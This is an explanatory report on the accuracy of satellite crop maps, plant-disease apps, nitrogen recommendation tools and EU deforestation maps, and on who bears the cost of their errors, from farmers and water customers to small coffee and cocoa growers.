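*Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson et al., 2014) sets out the standard remedy for errors in mapped area. An agency visits randomly chosen points in each map class and uses what it finds to correct the total area, instead of relying on a pixel count.

Suppose the second district has 100,000 hectares of farmland, of which the map shows 17,000 as maize. Surveyors visit 200 random points inside the mapped maize and find maize at 94 of them, or 47 percent. They visit another 200 in the remaining 83,000 hectares and find maize at 5, or 2.5 percent. The corrected area is:

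17,000 × 0.47 + 83,000 × 0.025 ≈ 10,000 hectares

With samples of this size, the true figure probably lies between about 8,000 and 12,000 hectares. Most of the uncertainty comes from the land mapped as something else, which is so large that one more maize field among its 200 points would add 415 hectares to the estimate. Extra visits are therefore more useful there. The correction fixes the total, but the map still doesn't show which of the flagged fields really grow maize.

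The method depends on a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, says that such a sample is the basis for judging a map's accuracy but isn't feasible for every map. Flooded roads and armed groups can make some places unreachable, and 400 field visits cost money. Many map-makers therefore test with the data they already have.

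### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Map-makers usually test their models by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Researchers disagree about how to divide the data.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argued that testing a model on randomly chosen parts of the data overstates its accuracy. They trained a model to predict the weight of living trees in central African forests, using inventories of 11.8 million trees. The model explained 53 percent of the variation when tested on random parts, but 14 percent when they set aside whole clusters of neighbouring sites for testing. A second model, given only each site's coordinates, did about as well as the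 first. The satellite and climate data had mostly served to identify where a site was, which let the model base its prediction on nearby forest. Adjei's shuffled test has the same weakness, with countries in place of clusters.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial cross-validation causes a worse problem than the one it is meant to fix. Much of a typical map lies fairly close to some training data, so a test that uses only distant points will exaggerate the map's errors. To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth and drew training samples from it 500 times. When the samples were spread evenly, random cross-validation came close to the true error, while spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated it. When the samples were clustered, random cross-validation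 underestimated the error, as Ploton and colleagues had said. A separate random sample of test points gave the correct error on average in every case.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues wanted to measure the accuracy of a whole map, including the easy parts near the data. Ploton and colleagues showed how models perform far from the data, which is closer to the situation of a country that borrows a model. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose choosing test points that are about as far from the training data as the places the model will map. They repeated the Amazon experiment and added a case in which the model moves to a new region, where even the spatial test overestimated its accuracy. A good score in a held-out country is therefore encouraging for the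 next country, but it doesn't replace field visits there.

Neither kind of cross-validation can measure accuracy in places where nobody collected data. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error in five European regions where subsidy records list the crop in every declared field. The researchers imitated field teams that skip small fields, steep slopes or high ground, and compared the resulting score with the true one. In Goriška, in western Slovenia, favouring large fields inflated the score by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing on separate five-kilometre blocks still left it 0.18 too high. Giving more weight to the few labels from neglected kinds of land reduced the error to about 0.07. The researchers chose regions where they expected large errors, so these are near the top of the range, and sampling along roads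 added almost no error there.

A cropland classifier in Kenya was probably less accurate than its score of 0.93 suggested. Its labels came from photographs taken with helmet-mounted cameras. Each photograph supplied two labels: the field in view counted as cropland, and the camera's position on the road counted as not cropland. Every "not cropland" example was therefore a road, but trees cover 44 percent of the region the classifier was supposed to map, and learning to tell fields from roads does little to teach it to tell fields from trees. After reweighting, Zaytar and colleagues estimated the score at 0.61, with a plausible range from 0.34 to 0.82 because the correction rests on the equivalent of about 20 labels out of 2,478. A few hundred labels collected away from the road would reduce this uncertainty more than any further statistical analysis.

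### Plant disease in photographs

Plant disease recognition had the same problem a decade ago. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a network on 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, most of them single leaves on a plain background. It identified the crop and disease correctly in 99 percent of the photographs set aside for testing. Its accuracy fell to about 31 percent on pictures taken under other conditions.

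The backgrounds were part of the problem. In *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a model on eight background pixels from each of these photographs, and it identified the correct class 49 percent of the time. The photographers had evidently worked through one disease at a time, with slightly different light or a different surface for each. The 99 percent figure therefore partly measured how well the network recognised a photo session.

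Training on field photographs helped but didn't remove the gap. *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan et al., 2019) tested a phone app on 720 diseased leaflets in a Tanzanian field. The app's accuracy score, which reflects both missed and false detections, dropped by 32 percent even on leaves with obvious symptoms, mainly because it missed more of them. A missed infection can spread to next year's field because farmers grow cassava from cuttings of the previous crop.

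Image models have improved greatly since then, so none of these percentages is a fair estimate for an app released in 2026. A buyer can still ask whether anyone has tested a new app on phone pictures from farms that supplied no training images.

### Who acts on these maps

None of these studies traces a wrong map to a particular farm or household, so the losses have to be inferred from how people use the maps. Zaytar and colleagues mention that agencies check the crops farmers declare for subsidies against satellite estimates, and that food-security analysts use satellite monitoring to flag regions at risk of hunger.

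When an agency checks subsidy claims against a crop map, most of the farmers the map contradicts may be honest. Suppose the agency uses the classifier that finds 80 percent of maize and mistakes 10 percent of other crops for maize, and 950 of 1,000 farmers who claim a maize subsidy really grow it. The map will contradict 190 of them, along with 45 of the 50 who don't. If the agency sends inspectors, it pays for 235 visits. If it withholds the money until farmers prove their claims, the 190 honest growers bear the cost. Growers with small or mixed fields would probably be overrepresented among them, because the classifier makes more mistakes on those fields. Forest maps can put coffee and cocoa growers in a similar position.

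Who loses from a wrong yield estimate depends on whether it is too high or too low. A planner who used the average yield of the other four countries in Adjei's data to estimate Nigeria's would have expected 2.4 times the recorded yield. If a government believes that estimate, it orders imports too late, and families who buy their food pay higher prices. For Rwanda, the same method would have underestimated the yield by 37 percent. The government might then import maize it didn't need, and local farmers would have to sell theirs for less.

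The model's developer is unlikely to pay in either case. Anyone can use Prithvi or AlphaEarth's data without buying a service from the developer, so a ministry that relies on them may have no contract to claim under. The farmer whose subsidy is late is even further removed from the developer and may not know that a satellite model was involved.

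## Nitrogen rate tools in the US Corn Belt

To check a recommended nitrogen rate, researchers have to grow the crop at several rates side by side, weigh each harvest, and calculate which rate would have earned the most. When they did this for 31 nitrogen tools in eight Midwestern states, even the best tool came close to the most profitable rate at fewer than half the sites. Machine learning hasn't clearly done better since. A rate that is too low costs only the farmer, but one that is too high can also put nitrate into other people's drinking water.

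### The most profitable rate

Corn (maize) needs nitrogen, but each extra kilogram adds less grain than the one before. Suppose a field responds like this, where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms per hectare:

yield = 6,000 + 50N − 0.125N² kg/ha

If corn sells for $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $1, the farmer's income after paying for nitrogen is:

0.20 × (6,000 + 50N − 0.125N²) − N = 1,200 + 9N − 0.025N² dollars/ha

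The farmer earns the most, $2,010 a hectare, at 180 kilograms of nitrogen (9 ÷ 0.05), where one more kilogram costs $1 and adds exactly $1 of grain. Yield peaks at 200 kilograms, but the last 20 kilograms cost $20 and add only $10 of grain.

An error of 40 kilograms either way costs $40 a hectare. At 140 kilograms, the farmer saves $40 on fertilizer but loses 400 kilograms of grain worth $80. At 220, the harvest is the same as at 180, so the extra $40 of fertilizer is wasted. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 20 kilograms costs $10 and an error of 80 costs $160.

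The farmer who applies 220 kilograms also leaves 40 kilograms of nitrogen that produced no grain. Some stays in the soil, some escapes into the air, and some washes out as nitrate. In *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) put the cost of preventing nitrate losses at $2.75 per kilogram of nitrogen, based on measures such as cover crops and buffer strips. If all 40 kilograms reached water, preventing that would have cost $110, almost three times what the farmer lost.

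### Why farmers add a little extra

In the formula, yield falls once the rate passes 200 kilograms. In many real fields it levels off instead. If yield stays at its peak of 11,000 kilograms, the best rate is still 180, but applying too much becomes cheaper:

| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Loss if yield falls after its peak ($/ha) | Loss if yield levels off ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 160 |
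| 140 | 40 | 40 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 40 | 30 |
| 260 | 160 | 70 |

Farmers also have to choose a nitrogen rate before they know the weather. Suppose the best rate is 140 kilograms per hectare in a dry season and 220 in a wet one, the two seasons are equally likely, and yield levels off in both. Compared with the best rate for each season, applying the average, 180, loses $30 a hectare in the dry season and $40 in the wet one, or $35 on average. Applying 200 loses $50 in the dry season and $10 in the wet one, or $30 on average. A farmer who adds 20 kilograms as a precaution therefore earns $5 a hectare more in the long run and has fewer poor harvests.

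Most of those 20 kilograms end up as surplus in either season. At $2.75 a kilogram, keeping that surplus out of water could cost about $50, ten times the farmer's gain. An advisory model that maximised the farmer's expected profit would also recommend the extra nitrogen.

### Thirty-one tools at 49 sites

Ransom and colleagues ran trials at two sites in each of the eight states in 2014, 2015 and 2016, plus an extra site in Missouri. About half were on working farms. Plots at each site received eight nitrogen rates from 0 to 315 kilograms a hectare, applied either all at planting or split, with 45 kilograms at planting and the rest when the corn had about nine leaves. The team fitted a curve to the yields and calculated the most profitable rate for each site.

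That rate averaged 169 kilograms for a single application and 159 for a split one, but it ranged from 0 to 315. Three sites didn't respond to nitrogen. Five needed more than 300 kilograms, probably because heavy rain had removed much of the nitrogen the researchers applied.

The table gives the share of sites where each recommendation fell within 30 kilograms of the best rate. The total of 31 tools counts a method twice if it was used at both times, and it includes the farm's usual rate.

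| Method | What sets the rate | All at planting | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | The farm's experience | 31% | 29% |
| Yield-goal formulas | Expected yield, sometimes with soil data | 14–35% | 14–41% |
| Preplant soil tests | Nitrate in the soil before planting | 13–34% | – |
| In-season soil tests | Nitrate in the soil some weeks after planting | – | 24–43% |
| Maximum Return to Nitrogen | Past trials in the region, and prices | 39% | 42% |
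| Maize-N | A computer simulation of the crop and soil | 18% | 14% |
| Canopy sensor | Light reflected by the leaves | – | 44% |

None of these tools uses machine learning, and the simplest ones did surprisingly well. Minnesota's yield-goal formula recommended about 168 kilograms almost everywhere and came close at 41 percent of sites when the application was split. Recommending the average of 159 kilograms at every site would have given a typical error of about 70 kilograms for split applications, matching the best of the tools. This comparison slightly favours the fixed rate, because nobody knew the average in advance. Only 10 of the 31 tools tended to recommend more nitrogen where the corn needed more, and the best of them explained just 20 percent of the variation.

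Some of the tools' misses may come from errors in the measured best rate they are judged against. Researchers estimate that rate from a few plots, and near the top of the yield curve a small change in yield can shift the estimate a lot. *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* puts the average uncertainty in the measured rate at 81 kilograms a hectare. Even a perfect tool would therefore miss the measured rate by more than 30 kilograms a hectare at some sites.

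Money is a better measure because it gives little weight to small errors. Compared with the best rate, average losses were $269 a hectare for Maize-N and $50 to $154 for the other tools, including the cost of spreading fertilizer and testing soil. The differences among the other tools were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Yield-goal formulas had the highest environmental costs because several recommended at least 58 kilograms too much on average.

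### Machine learning and cheaper trials

Researchers have repeatedly used the same trials, though 49 sites over three seasons is little data to train a model on. Ransom (2023), in *Combining Corn N Recommendation Tools*, used machine learning to combine several tools on these trials. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) replayed the data to test an algorithm that learns from one rate at a time, as a farmer does. Success on these trials would be weak evidence of how a tool performs in a season unlike any of those three.

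The most informative recent test is *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (Wang and Yang, 2026), which used 892 yield curves from two long-running wheat experiments in England and scored each recommendation by the profit it would have lost. It found that a model can predict yields well and still give poor advice, because the best rate depends on how much grain each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds. In one example, a prediction that was wrong by 1.5 tonnes a hectare at every rate still led to exactly the right recommendation. Another was wrong by only 0.24 tonnes but led to a recommendation of 50 kilograms too much nitrogen.

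At normal prices, all six of their models lost more profit than RB209, the standard British fertilizer guide. Across all the prices they tested, machine learning alone had a median loss worth 70 kilograms of wheat a hectare, compared with 35 for the guide. The models did better than the guide when nitrogen was very expensive, because the guide's rate didn't change with prices. (In the corn example above, doubling the price of nitrogen lowers the best rate from 180 to 160 kilograms.) That advantage may not apply in the Corn Belt, where Maximum Return to Nitrogen already accounts for prices.

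Wang and Yang got their best results by starting with the guide's rate and letting the model make a limited correction. The median loss was almost the same as the guide's, at 33 kilograms, but the number of curves with losses above 300 kilograms fell from 42 to 37 out of roughly 340. They present this as free insurance against rare, expensive errors. They may be right, but a difference of five curves is weak evidence.

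A nitrogen recommendation can lower grain protein even when it has little effect on yield, as happened in field trials of a machine-learning system in the 2024–25 season. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) compares the model's rate of 197 kilograms a hectare with the agronomists' 320 at five sites, three of them at Harper Adams University in England. The lower rate was on the flat part of the yield curve, so the other 123 kilograms added little grain. But the lower rate produced grain with less protein at all five sites, which matters to a farmer who sells to a flour mill. The agronomists' rate was also easy to beat on cost because it was well above the 219 kilograms that the standard guide recommended in Wang and Yang's main experiment.

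In Iowa, the biggest advance has been in collecting data. The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, led by Iowa State University, has run more than 1,400 trials on farms since 2022. Farmers' own machinery varies the rate across the field, which cuts the cost of a trial by 90 percent. Iowa State University Extension's *Residual soil nitrogen from crop year 2025* reports average best rates equivalent to 220 kilograms a hectare in 2023, 251 in 2024 and 192 in 2025. A farmer who applied 2024's average in 2025 would have used 59 kilograms a hectare too much, which would have cost about $49 a hectare on the example curve that levels off.

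In *How Close Are Farmer-Applied Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates To The Economic Optimum?*, Baum and Archontoulis found that about a third of fields across 755 of the trials had received too little nitrogen, with large differences between years. A tool that recommended lower rates for everyone would have hurt the farmers of those fields.

The initiative used its trials to build N-FACT, an online tool released in February 2025. According to Iowa Corn's *2025 February Stewardship Advocate* (2025), it combines the trial data with a crop simulation and gives a range of likely best rates, based on details such as location, rainfall and soil nitrate. It has replaced Maximum Return to Nitrogen in Iowa, according to the Iowa Soybean Association's *4R nutrient stewardship event*, and more than 7,000 people have used it. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number when the best rate varies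 this much. The number of users doesn't show how often the ranges are right. To test that, researchers could record N-FACT's ranges each spring for fields entering that year's trials, then count after harvest how many contained the best rate.

### Nitrate in central Iowa's water

In June 2026 Central Iowa Water Works, which serves about 600,000 people in and around Des Moines, banned lawn watering. *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering ban for 600,000 people* (Cramer, 2026) attributes the ban to a jump in demand and persistently high nitrate in the rivers that supply the system. Treatment plants can remove only a limited amount of nitrate each day, so using less water helps them stay within the federal limit for drinking water. The utility lifted its last restrictions in late July, according to *Central Iowa Water Works Ends Water Use Restrictions* (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, 2026).

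Nobody has traced this nitrate to a particular recommendation, and doing so would be very hard. Most of it comes from farmland, but soil also releases nitrogen naturally, and rain determines when it reaches a river. The autumn before the ban, Iowa State researchers sampled 34 of their trial fields and found at least 20 pounds of leftover nitrogen an acre (22 kilograms a hectare) in 40 percent of them. They think a warm, wet season had released so much nitrogen from the soil that the corn needed less fertilizer than usual. Spring rain can wash leftover nitrogen into drains and streams, so it may have contributed to the high levels in June.

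Water customers pay through their bills to have the nitrate removed. Des Moines Water Works sued drainage districts in three upstream farming counties in 2015 to recover the cost. It lost in 2017, after Iowa's supreme court confirmed that the districts were immune from claims for damages. The utility hadn't sued individual farmers, and it would have struggled to show whose fertilizer was in the river.

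Smaller towns have the same problem with fewer customers to share the expense. Iowa recorded 36 nitrate violations in drinking water in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025* (2026). Some households now pay for treatment both through their utility and at home. Cramer's *Experts say reverse osmosis may be effective* (2026) describes homeowners looking into filters for their own taps.

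### The BMP Challenge

If farmers over-apply fertilizer because they fear a poor harvest, someone else could take on that risk. In 2002, the US government approved a small pilot for corn growers in Iowa, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. For an extra premium on their crop insurance, they could insure against a recommended fertilizer rate failing to produce the expected yield (USDA, *FCIC Approves Pilot Program to Encourage Reduced Fertilizer Usage*, 2002).

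A longer-running scheme, the BMP (best management practice) Challenge, was started in 2000 and run by the company Agflex with the charity American Farmland Trust and the IPM Institute of North America. Agflex's *Optimizing Net Returns with Nitrogen Efficiency for Corn Production* (2014) sets out the terms. The farmer applied a recommended rate, usually a university's, to most of a field and the usual rate to a check strip 40 to 80 feet wide. At harvest, the farmer and a crop adviser compared the strip with the corn on either side. If the recommended rate had earned less after fertilizer savings, the scheme paid the difference for the whole field. If it had earned more, the scheme asked the farmer to contribute a third of the fertilizer savings, up to $6 an acre.

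A single strip gives only a rough comparison because a patch of better soil can skew the result, but 27 of 28 farmers in a survey called the method fair.

Between 2000 and 2013, farmers completed the nitrogen programme on 174 fields covering about 8,200 acres (3,300 hectares). Yields averaged 170 bushels an acre at the recommended rates, compared with 177 on the check strips. After fertilizer savings, farmers earned an average of $12 an acre less at the recommended rate, with results ranging from a loss of $502 to a gain of $159. The farmers' habit of adding extra nitrogen was therefore more profitable on average, at least over a period that included unusually high corn prices.

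The scheme paid out $147,786 on these fields, about $18 an acre. The figures for 2010 to 2013 are hard to reconcile, because payouts of $15,234 would cover less than a quarter of the reported average loss of $20 an acre, unless the losses were mostly on small fields. Participants applied 357,000 pounds less nitrogen, so the payouts came to 41 cents a pound, or about 91 cents a kilogram. Ransom and colleagues put the cost of preventing nitrogen loss at $2.75 a kilogram. By that measure, the payouts would be good value if at least a third of the nitrogen would otherwise have been lost, although advisers and administration cost extra.

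The scheme could not pay for itself. From 2010, farmers contributed about $13,000, while the scheme paid out $162,000 across all its programmes, including one for reduced tillage. Grants and the partners' own money covered the rest. In late 2010, guidance from the federal conservation service called for at least six or seven replicated strips in each field, which Agflex considered unaffordable. Congress left the approach out of the 2014 farm bill.

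In its last season, the scheme covered 39 fields that used Adapt-N, software from Cornell University that recommends nitrogen rates. The scheme is a rare case of someone other than the farmer taking the risk on a software recommendation.

### Current guarantees and warranties

Practical Farmers of Iowa offers a simpler guarantee in seven states. A farmer who cuts nitrogen by about 20 pounds an acre receives $5 an acre, plus another $30 if the yield falls below 95 percent of the farm's ten-year average. The farmer must already have crop insurance, and does not receive the $30 if that insurance pays for losses from events such as hail, wind or flooding. Organic land and land in a private carbon programme don't qualify.

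The guarantee covers only a small shortfall. On a farm that averages 200 bushels an acre, a 5 percent drop costs the farmer $40 an acre at $4 a bushel. The scheme pays $35 and the farmer saves about $8 on fertilizer, which roughly covers the loss. A 10 percent drop costs $80, but the payment stays the same. The scheme also carries basis risk, because a dry summer can trigger a payment that has nothing to do with nitrogen, and a good summer can hide a real loss.

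On average, 9 percent of enrolled acres received the $30 payment between 2022 and 2025. The $5 payments for 2025 totalled $130,803, which implies about 26,000 acres, a tiny share of the millions planted with corn in Iowa alone. The 9 percent may understate how often a reduced rate falls short, since farmers can withdraw a field at any time without penalty and apply more nitrogen if heavy spring rain washes it away.

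Commercial warranties cover far more land, but they mostly promote sales. With Growers Edge's *Crop Plan Warranty*, a farm retailer or manufacturer recommends a package of products and pays the warranty premium when the farmer buys the package. The warranty pays out if the crop yields less than a benchmark, which is either the farm's past yield or the yield of an untreated check strip. The check-strip version requires at least 250 acres (about 100 hectares), which rules out small farms. Grant's *Growers Edge protects over 1 million acres of farmland from downside risk* reports that the warranties cover hundreds of growers. The company advertises large increases in its clients' seed and pesticide sales, but its page gives no payout figures.

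Such a warranty may pay little. For the 2024 season, Co-Alliance (2023), a farm supply cooperative, required farmers to buy seed for at least 250 acres, buy fungicide or similar products for the same area, and apply everything as recommended. The benchmark was 105 percent of normal yield. Farmers would receive $10 an acre if they harvested 90 to 104 percent of the benchmark, and $20 an acre if they harvested 80 to 89 percent. With the benchmark of 195 bushels an acre in the cooperative's example, a farmer who harvested 156 would lose $156 an acre at $4 a bushel and receive $20.

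An average harvest also falls below that benchmark and earns $10, so in many years the warranty works more like a discount on the products. As with the nitrogen guarantee, a crop insurance payment on the same acres cancels the warranty.

### Why few companies guarantee a rate

One obstacle is adverse selection, when the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to join. Suppose claims would average $4 an acre on half of all fields and $20 on the other half. A premium of $12 an acre covers the claims only if farmers enroll both groups of fields equally. Farmers who expect to claim $4 have little reason to pay $12, and without them the provider has to charge $20. A farmer who has worked a field for thirty years often knows which group it belongs to, but a software company usually doesn't.

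Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A farmer with a full guarantee might spend less on weed control, for example. A check strip helps because weeds would lower yields in both the strip and the rest of the field, but the farmer could still skew the result by looking after the strip better. Low flat payments are a cruder protection that leaves most of the loss with the farmer. This gives the farmer good reason to look after the crop, but it also makes the guarantee less useful.

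Claims for crop losses caused by bad nitrogen recommendations tend to come at the same time. Iowa's average best nitrogen rate rose by 31 kilograms a hectare between 2023 and 2024, so a tool tuned to 2023 would have recommended too little for many fields in 2024. A software company that had guaranteed its recommendations for all those fields would have faced the claims in a single autumn. Most software companies avoid this by disclaiming crop losses in their contracts.

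A retailer can recover the cost of a warranty by selling more seed and fungicide, but recommending less nitrogen doesn't bring in extra sales. Apart from some farmers, the people who benefit most from reduced nitrogen use are those who drink the water. Minnesota has started to act on this by offering farmers in certain drinking water supply areas financial help with nitrogen management.

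## European deforestation maps and small coffee and cocoa growers

From 30 December 2026, larger companies may sell coffee or cocoa in the European Union only if they can show that it didn't come from land cleared of forest after 2020. Companies and officials will check this partly with satellite maps, which label many old coffee farms as forest. The EU's own map is not legally binding, so a wrong label doesn't make coffee illegal, but it makes the coffee more trouble to buy, and an importer can avoid that trouble by buying elsewhere.

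### What the regulation requires

The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR, Regulation 2023/1115) covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. The goods must come from land that was not converted from forest to farmland after 31 December 2020, and the producer must have obeyed the laws of the country of origin.

Before selling the goods, the importer files a due diligence statement. It includes the product, the quantity, the supplier and the coordinates of the land (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026, *GFC2020*). A single point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares. Unless the country counts as low risk, the importer must also assess the risk of deforestation and collect more evidence if that risk is more than negligible. The maximum fine for companies that break the rules must be at least 4 percent of their annual EU turnover.

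The EU has postponed the law twice. Micro and small businesses now have until 30 June 2027 to comply, except for products that an older timber law already covered (EY, 2026). Everyone else must comply from 30 December 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission ruled out a further delay and kept the main due diligence duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. At the end of October, Euronews still treated the law as about to start (*EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in*, 2026). So as of early December 2026, no importer has had to comply.

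The Commission expects its simplifications to cut compliance costs by about 75 percent compared with the original plan. VATupdate's *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) attributes much of this to lighter rules for small producers who put their own goods on the EU market. A coffee grower who sells to a local trader gains little from these rules, because the importer still needs the plot's coordinates.

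### How an old farm comes to look newly cleared

The regulation defines forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over five metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground. The definition excludes land used mainly for farming, including coffee and cocoa grown under shade trees, even if the land meets all of these thresholds. Satellite images of a shaded coffee farm show mostly the shade trees, because the coffee bushes are underneath.

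If a map of 2020 labels that farm as forest, and a cooperative declares the same coordinates as a coffee plot in 2026, the plot appears to have gone from forest to coffee even if the land has not changed.

Software that detects lost tree cover may also record ordinary farm work, such as pruning shade trees and replacing ageing stock, as clearing. For *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) examined old high-resolution images of places where tree crops stood on land with recorded forest loss between 2000 and 2020. In 36 percent of the sampled places, someone had cleared forest for the crop. In another 35 percent, growers had replanted or managed an existing plantation, usually a smallholding.

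### The accuracy of the EU's map

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, publishes a world map showing whether each 10-metre square was forest in 2020. Bourgoin and colleagues built version 2 from 35 existing datasets. They started with all areas that several maps showed as tree cover, added forest that had temporarily lost its trees, and then removed low vegetation, cropland, towns and land cleared for farming before the cut-off. These steps removed 578 million hectares. The step for agroforestry (crops grown among trees) removed only 2.45 million hectares, because there are no good worldwide data on shaded crops.

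To test the map, experts used detailed images to classify 21,752 sites. An earlier project had spread these sites across 149 zones according to climate and population density. A second group rechecked about 4,000 of them, including all the doubtful ones, and agreed with the first group on 93 percent. The map classified 91.5 percent of the land correctly. It missed 8 percent of the forest, and 18 percent of the land it showed as forest was something else, compared with 24.6 percent in Africa.

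The relevant figure for the chance that the map will mislabel an old coffee farm as forest is the share of non-forest land that it labels as forest, not the 18 percent. Worldwide that share was 8.6 percent, but much non-forest land is desert, grassland or open fields, which hardly resemble forest. The map labelled about 20 percent of sites with agricultural trees as forest, and these errors clustered in western Africa, especially Cameroon. But these sites include orchards and oil palms in neat rows, which are easier to recognise than shaded coffee.

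### Tests on coffee and cocoa farms

Other researchers have tested the maps closer to the farms. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, checked the JRC map against their own reference sites in South America. In *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR Compliance at Farm Level*, Space Intelligence, which sells a rival map, scored maps by whether they passed or failed each farm. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *New mapping system ends farm mislabeling, protecting coffee and cacao trade* gives a figure for coffee-growing zones in Latin America. In Mexico, researchers at Germany's Thünen Institute looked at 600 coffee plots of one to five hectares, many of them decades old. Lippe, Freitas Beyer and Köthke (2025) presented the project in *Harnessing earth observation data to verify deforestation-free risk compliance under the EUDR*, and Lippe gave the early results to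 Mongabay for *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025).

| Source | What it tested | Land wrongly treated as forest or farms wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgoin and colleagues | All non-forest land | 8.6% |
| Bourgoin and colleagues | Sites with agricultural trees | About 20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reference sites in South America | 10% |
| Space Intelligence | Compliant farms | 14% |
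| Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT | Coffee zones in Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico | More than 50% |
| Mongabay | Mexican coffee plots, using available maps | About 75% |

The first four figures concern version 2 of the JRC map and cover many kinds of land or farm. The two highest come from coffee regions where growers commonly use shade, which probably explains most of the difference. They are also the least certain, because the Alliance doesn't explain in its announcement how it sampled the coffee zones and is promoting its own dataset, and the Mexican result is preliminary. Even so, a map could easily be wrong about one farm in seven overall and more than half the farms in a district of heavily shaded coffee.

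A map can become more accurate on average without improving much for small growers. Between versions 1 and 2 of the JRC's forest map, the area that the JRC mapped as forest but Jiang and colleagues mapped as tree crops fell from 5.5 million hectares to 3.27 million. It fell by 53 percent in Brazil but only 12 percent in Colombia. Version 2 generally maps Colombia's large oil palm plantations correctly, but it still labels many small coffee plots as forest in the Coffee Triangle, the country's best-known growing region.

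The World Cocoa Foundation, an industry group, and the Alliance tested maps in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire in 2025. At least four people interpreted each high-resolution reference image. Louis Reymondin of the Alliance says in Mongabay's *Hybrid mapping method key to EUDR cocoa compliance, study finds* that global open datasets are "not recommended for deforestation-free compliance in such contexts". Local maps tended to do better because their makers usually train them on field data from the same landscape.

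None of these tests used version 3 of the JRC map. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 3 is more accurate and that its total forest area closely matches the UN's global estimate. The matching total is weak evidence that the map is accurate for coffee farms, because opposite errors can cancel out, as with the maize maps.

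A better model may help if it is trained on the right crops. *PlantationBench* (Tsao and Lobell, 2025) contains 32,645 points across Africa, each labeled as tree plantation or natural forest. A classifier built on AlphaEarth, Google's pretrained satellite model, was 95 percent accurate when trained on data from across the continent. In separate tests, Tsao and Lobell withheld one country or one crop from the training data for their own models. Accuracy fell in both cases, and the lack of examples of the same crop reduced it most. More than three-quarters of the plantation points are cashew in Benin or mango in Côte d'Ivoire, so even the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of accuracy on shaded cocoa.

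### A map that nobody has to use

The JRC describes its map as non-mandatory, non-exclusive and not legally binding, so an importer may ignore it or use another map. A forest label doesn't prove that a farm broke the law, and an importer can't use the absence of one as proof that it did enough checking.

Importers and national authorities both plan to compare plots with maps, but the regulation doesn't specify which map to use. Mongabay reports that a review of 21 global maps found only two that covered everything in the EU's definition of forest. An importer could clear a shipment using one map, and an inspector could then question it using another. A cautious importer therefore has reason to prefer farms that pass on every map an inspector might use, so one wrong map can count against a grower even if the others are right.

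Authorities may also use AI directly. *Validation of commodity prediction models to support the implementation of EUDR* (van Valkengoed, Numbisi and colleagues) describes a European Space Agency project that uses a neural network to check declared plots for deforestation after 2020 and for the crop the importer declared. If the network can't recognise coffee under shade, an honest grower could fail the second check as well as the first.

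### Who has to disprove a false alarm

By law, the importer must show that the risk is negligible, but the evidence is usually in the village. It might be an old photograph, a land record or the age of the coffee trees, and someone has to go and collect it.

Little published evidence exists on what it costs to check a flagged farm, so the figures in this example are invented. A cooperative has 1,000 growers who each sell 500 kilograms of coffee a year. The importer earns 15 cents a kilogram, or $75,000 a year from the cooperative, and checking one farm costs $60. If the map flags 14 percent of the farms, the checks cost $8,400 and the importer will probably pay. If it flags three-quarters, they cost $45,000, more than half of the importer's earnings from the cooperative that year. The importer could buy the same 500 tonnes from one large estate and have only one farm to check.

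A grower who loses the importer must find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price. Neither the mapmaker nor the importer owes the grower anything under the regulation, and the importer is free to buy elsewhere.

The cost is easier to justify if the evidence can be reused. Whether a plot was a coffee farm in 2020 won't change, so one visit could settle it for every later harvest. In the example, spreading the $45,000 over five years brings it to $9,000 a year. But if the first importer keeps the report private, the next one has to pay for another visit.

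### Predicted and documented exclusion

Most of the literature predicts that growers will lose buyers. Lippe told Mongabay that relying too much on maps could lead large companies to avoid smallholders, an outcome he called "perverse". Reymondin expects buyers to avoid areas that maps wrongly show as high risk. *Navigating the new EU Deforestation Regulation in the coffee industry*, which draws on a survey and interviews with coffee importers, also warns of false alarms, particularly for smallholders. These people know the trade well, but none identifies a grower who lost a buyer because of a wrong forest label.

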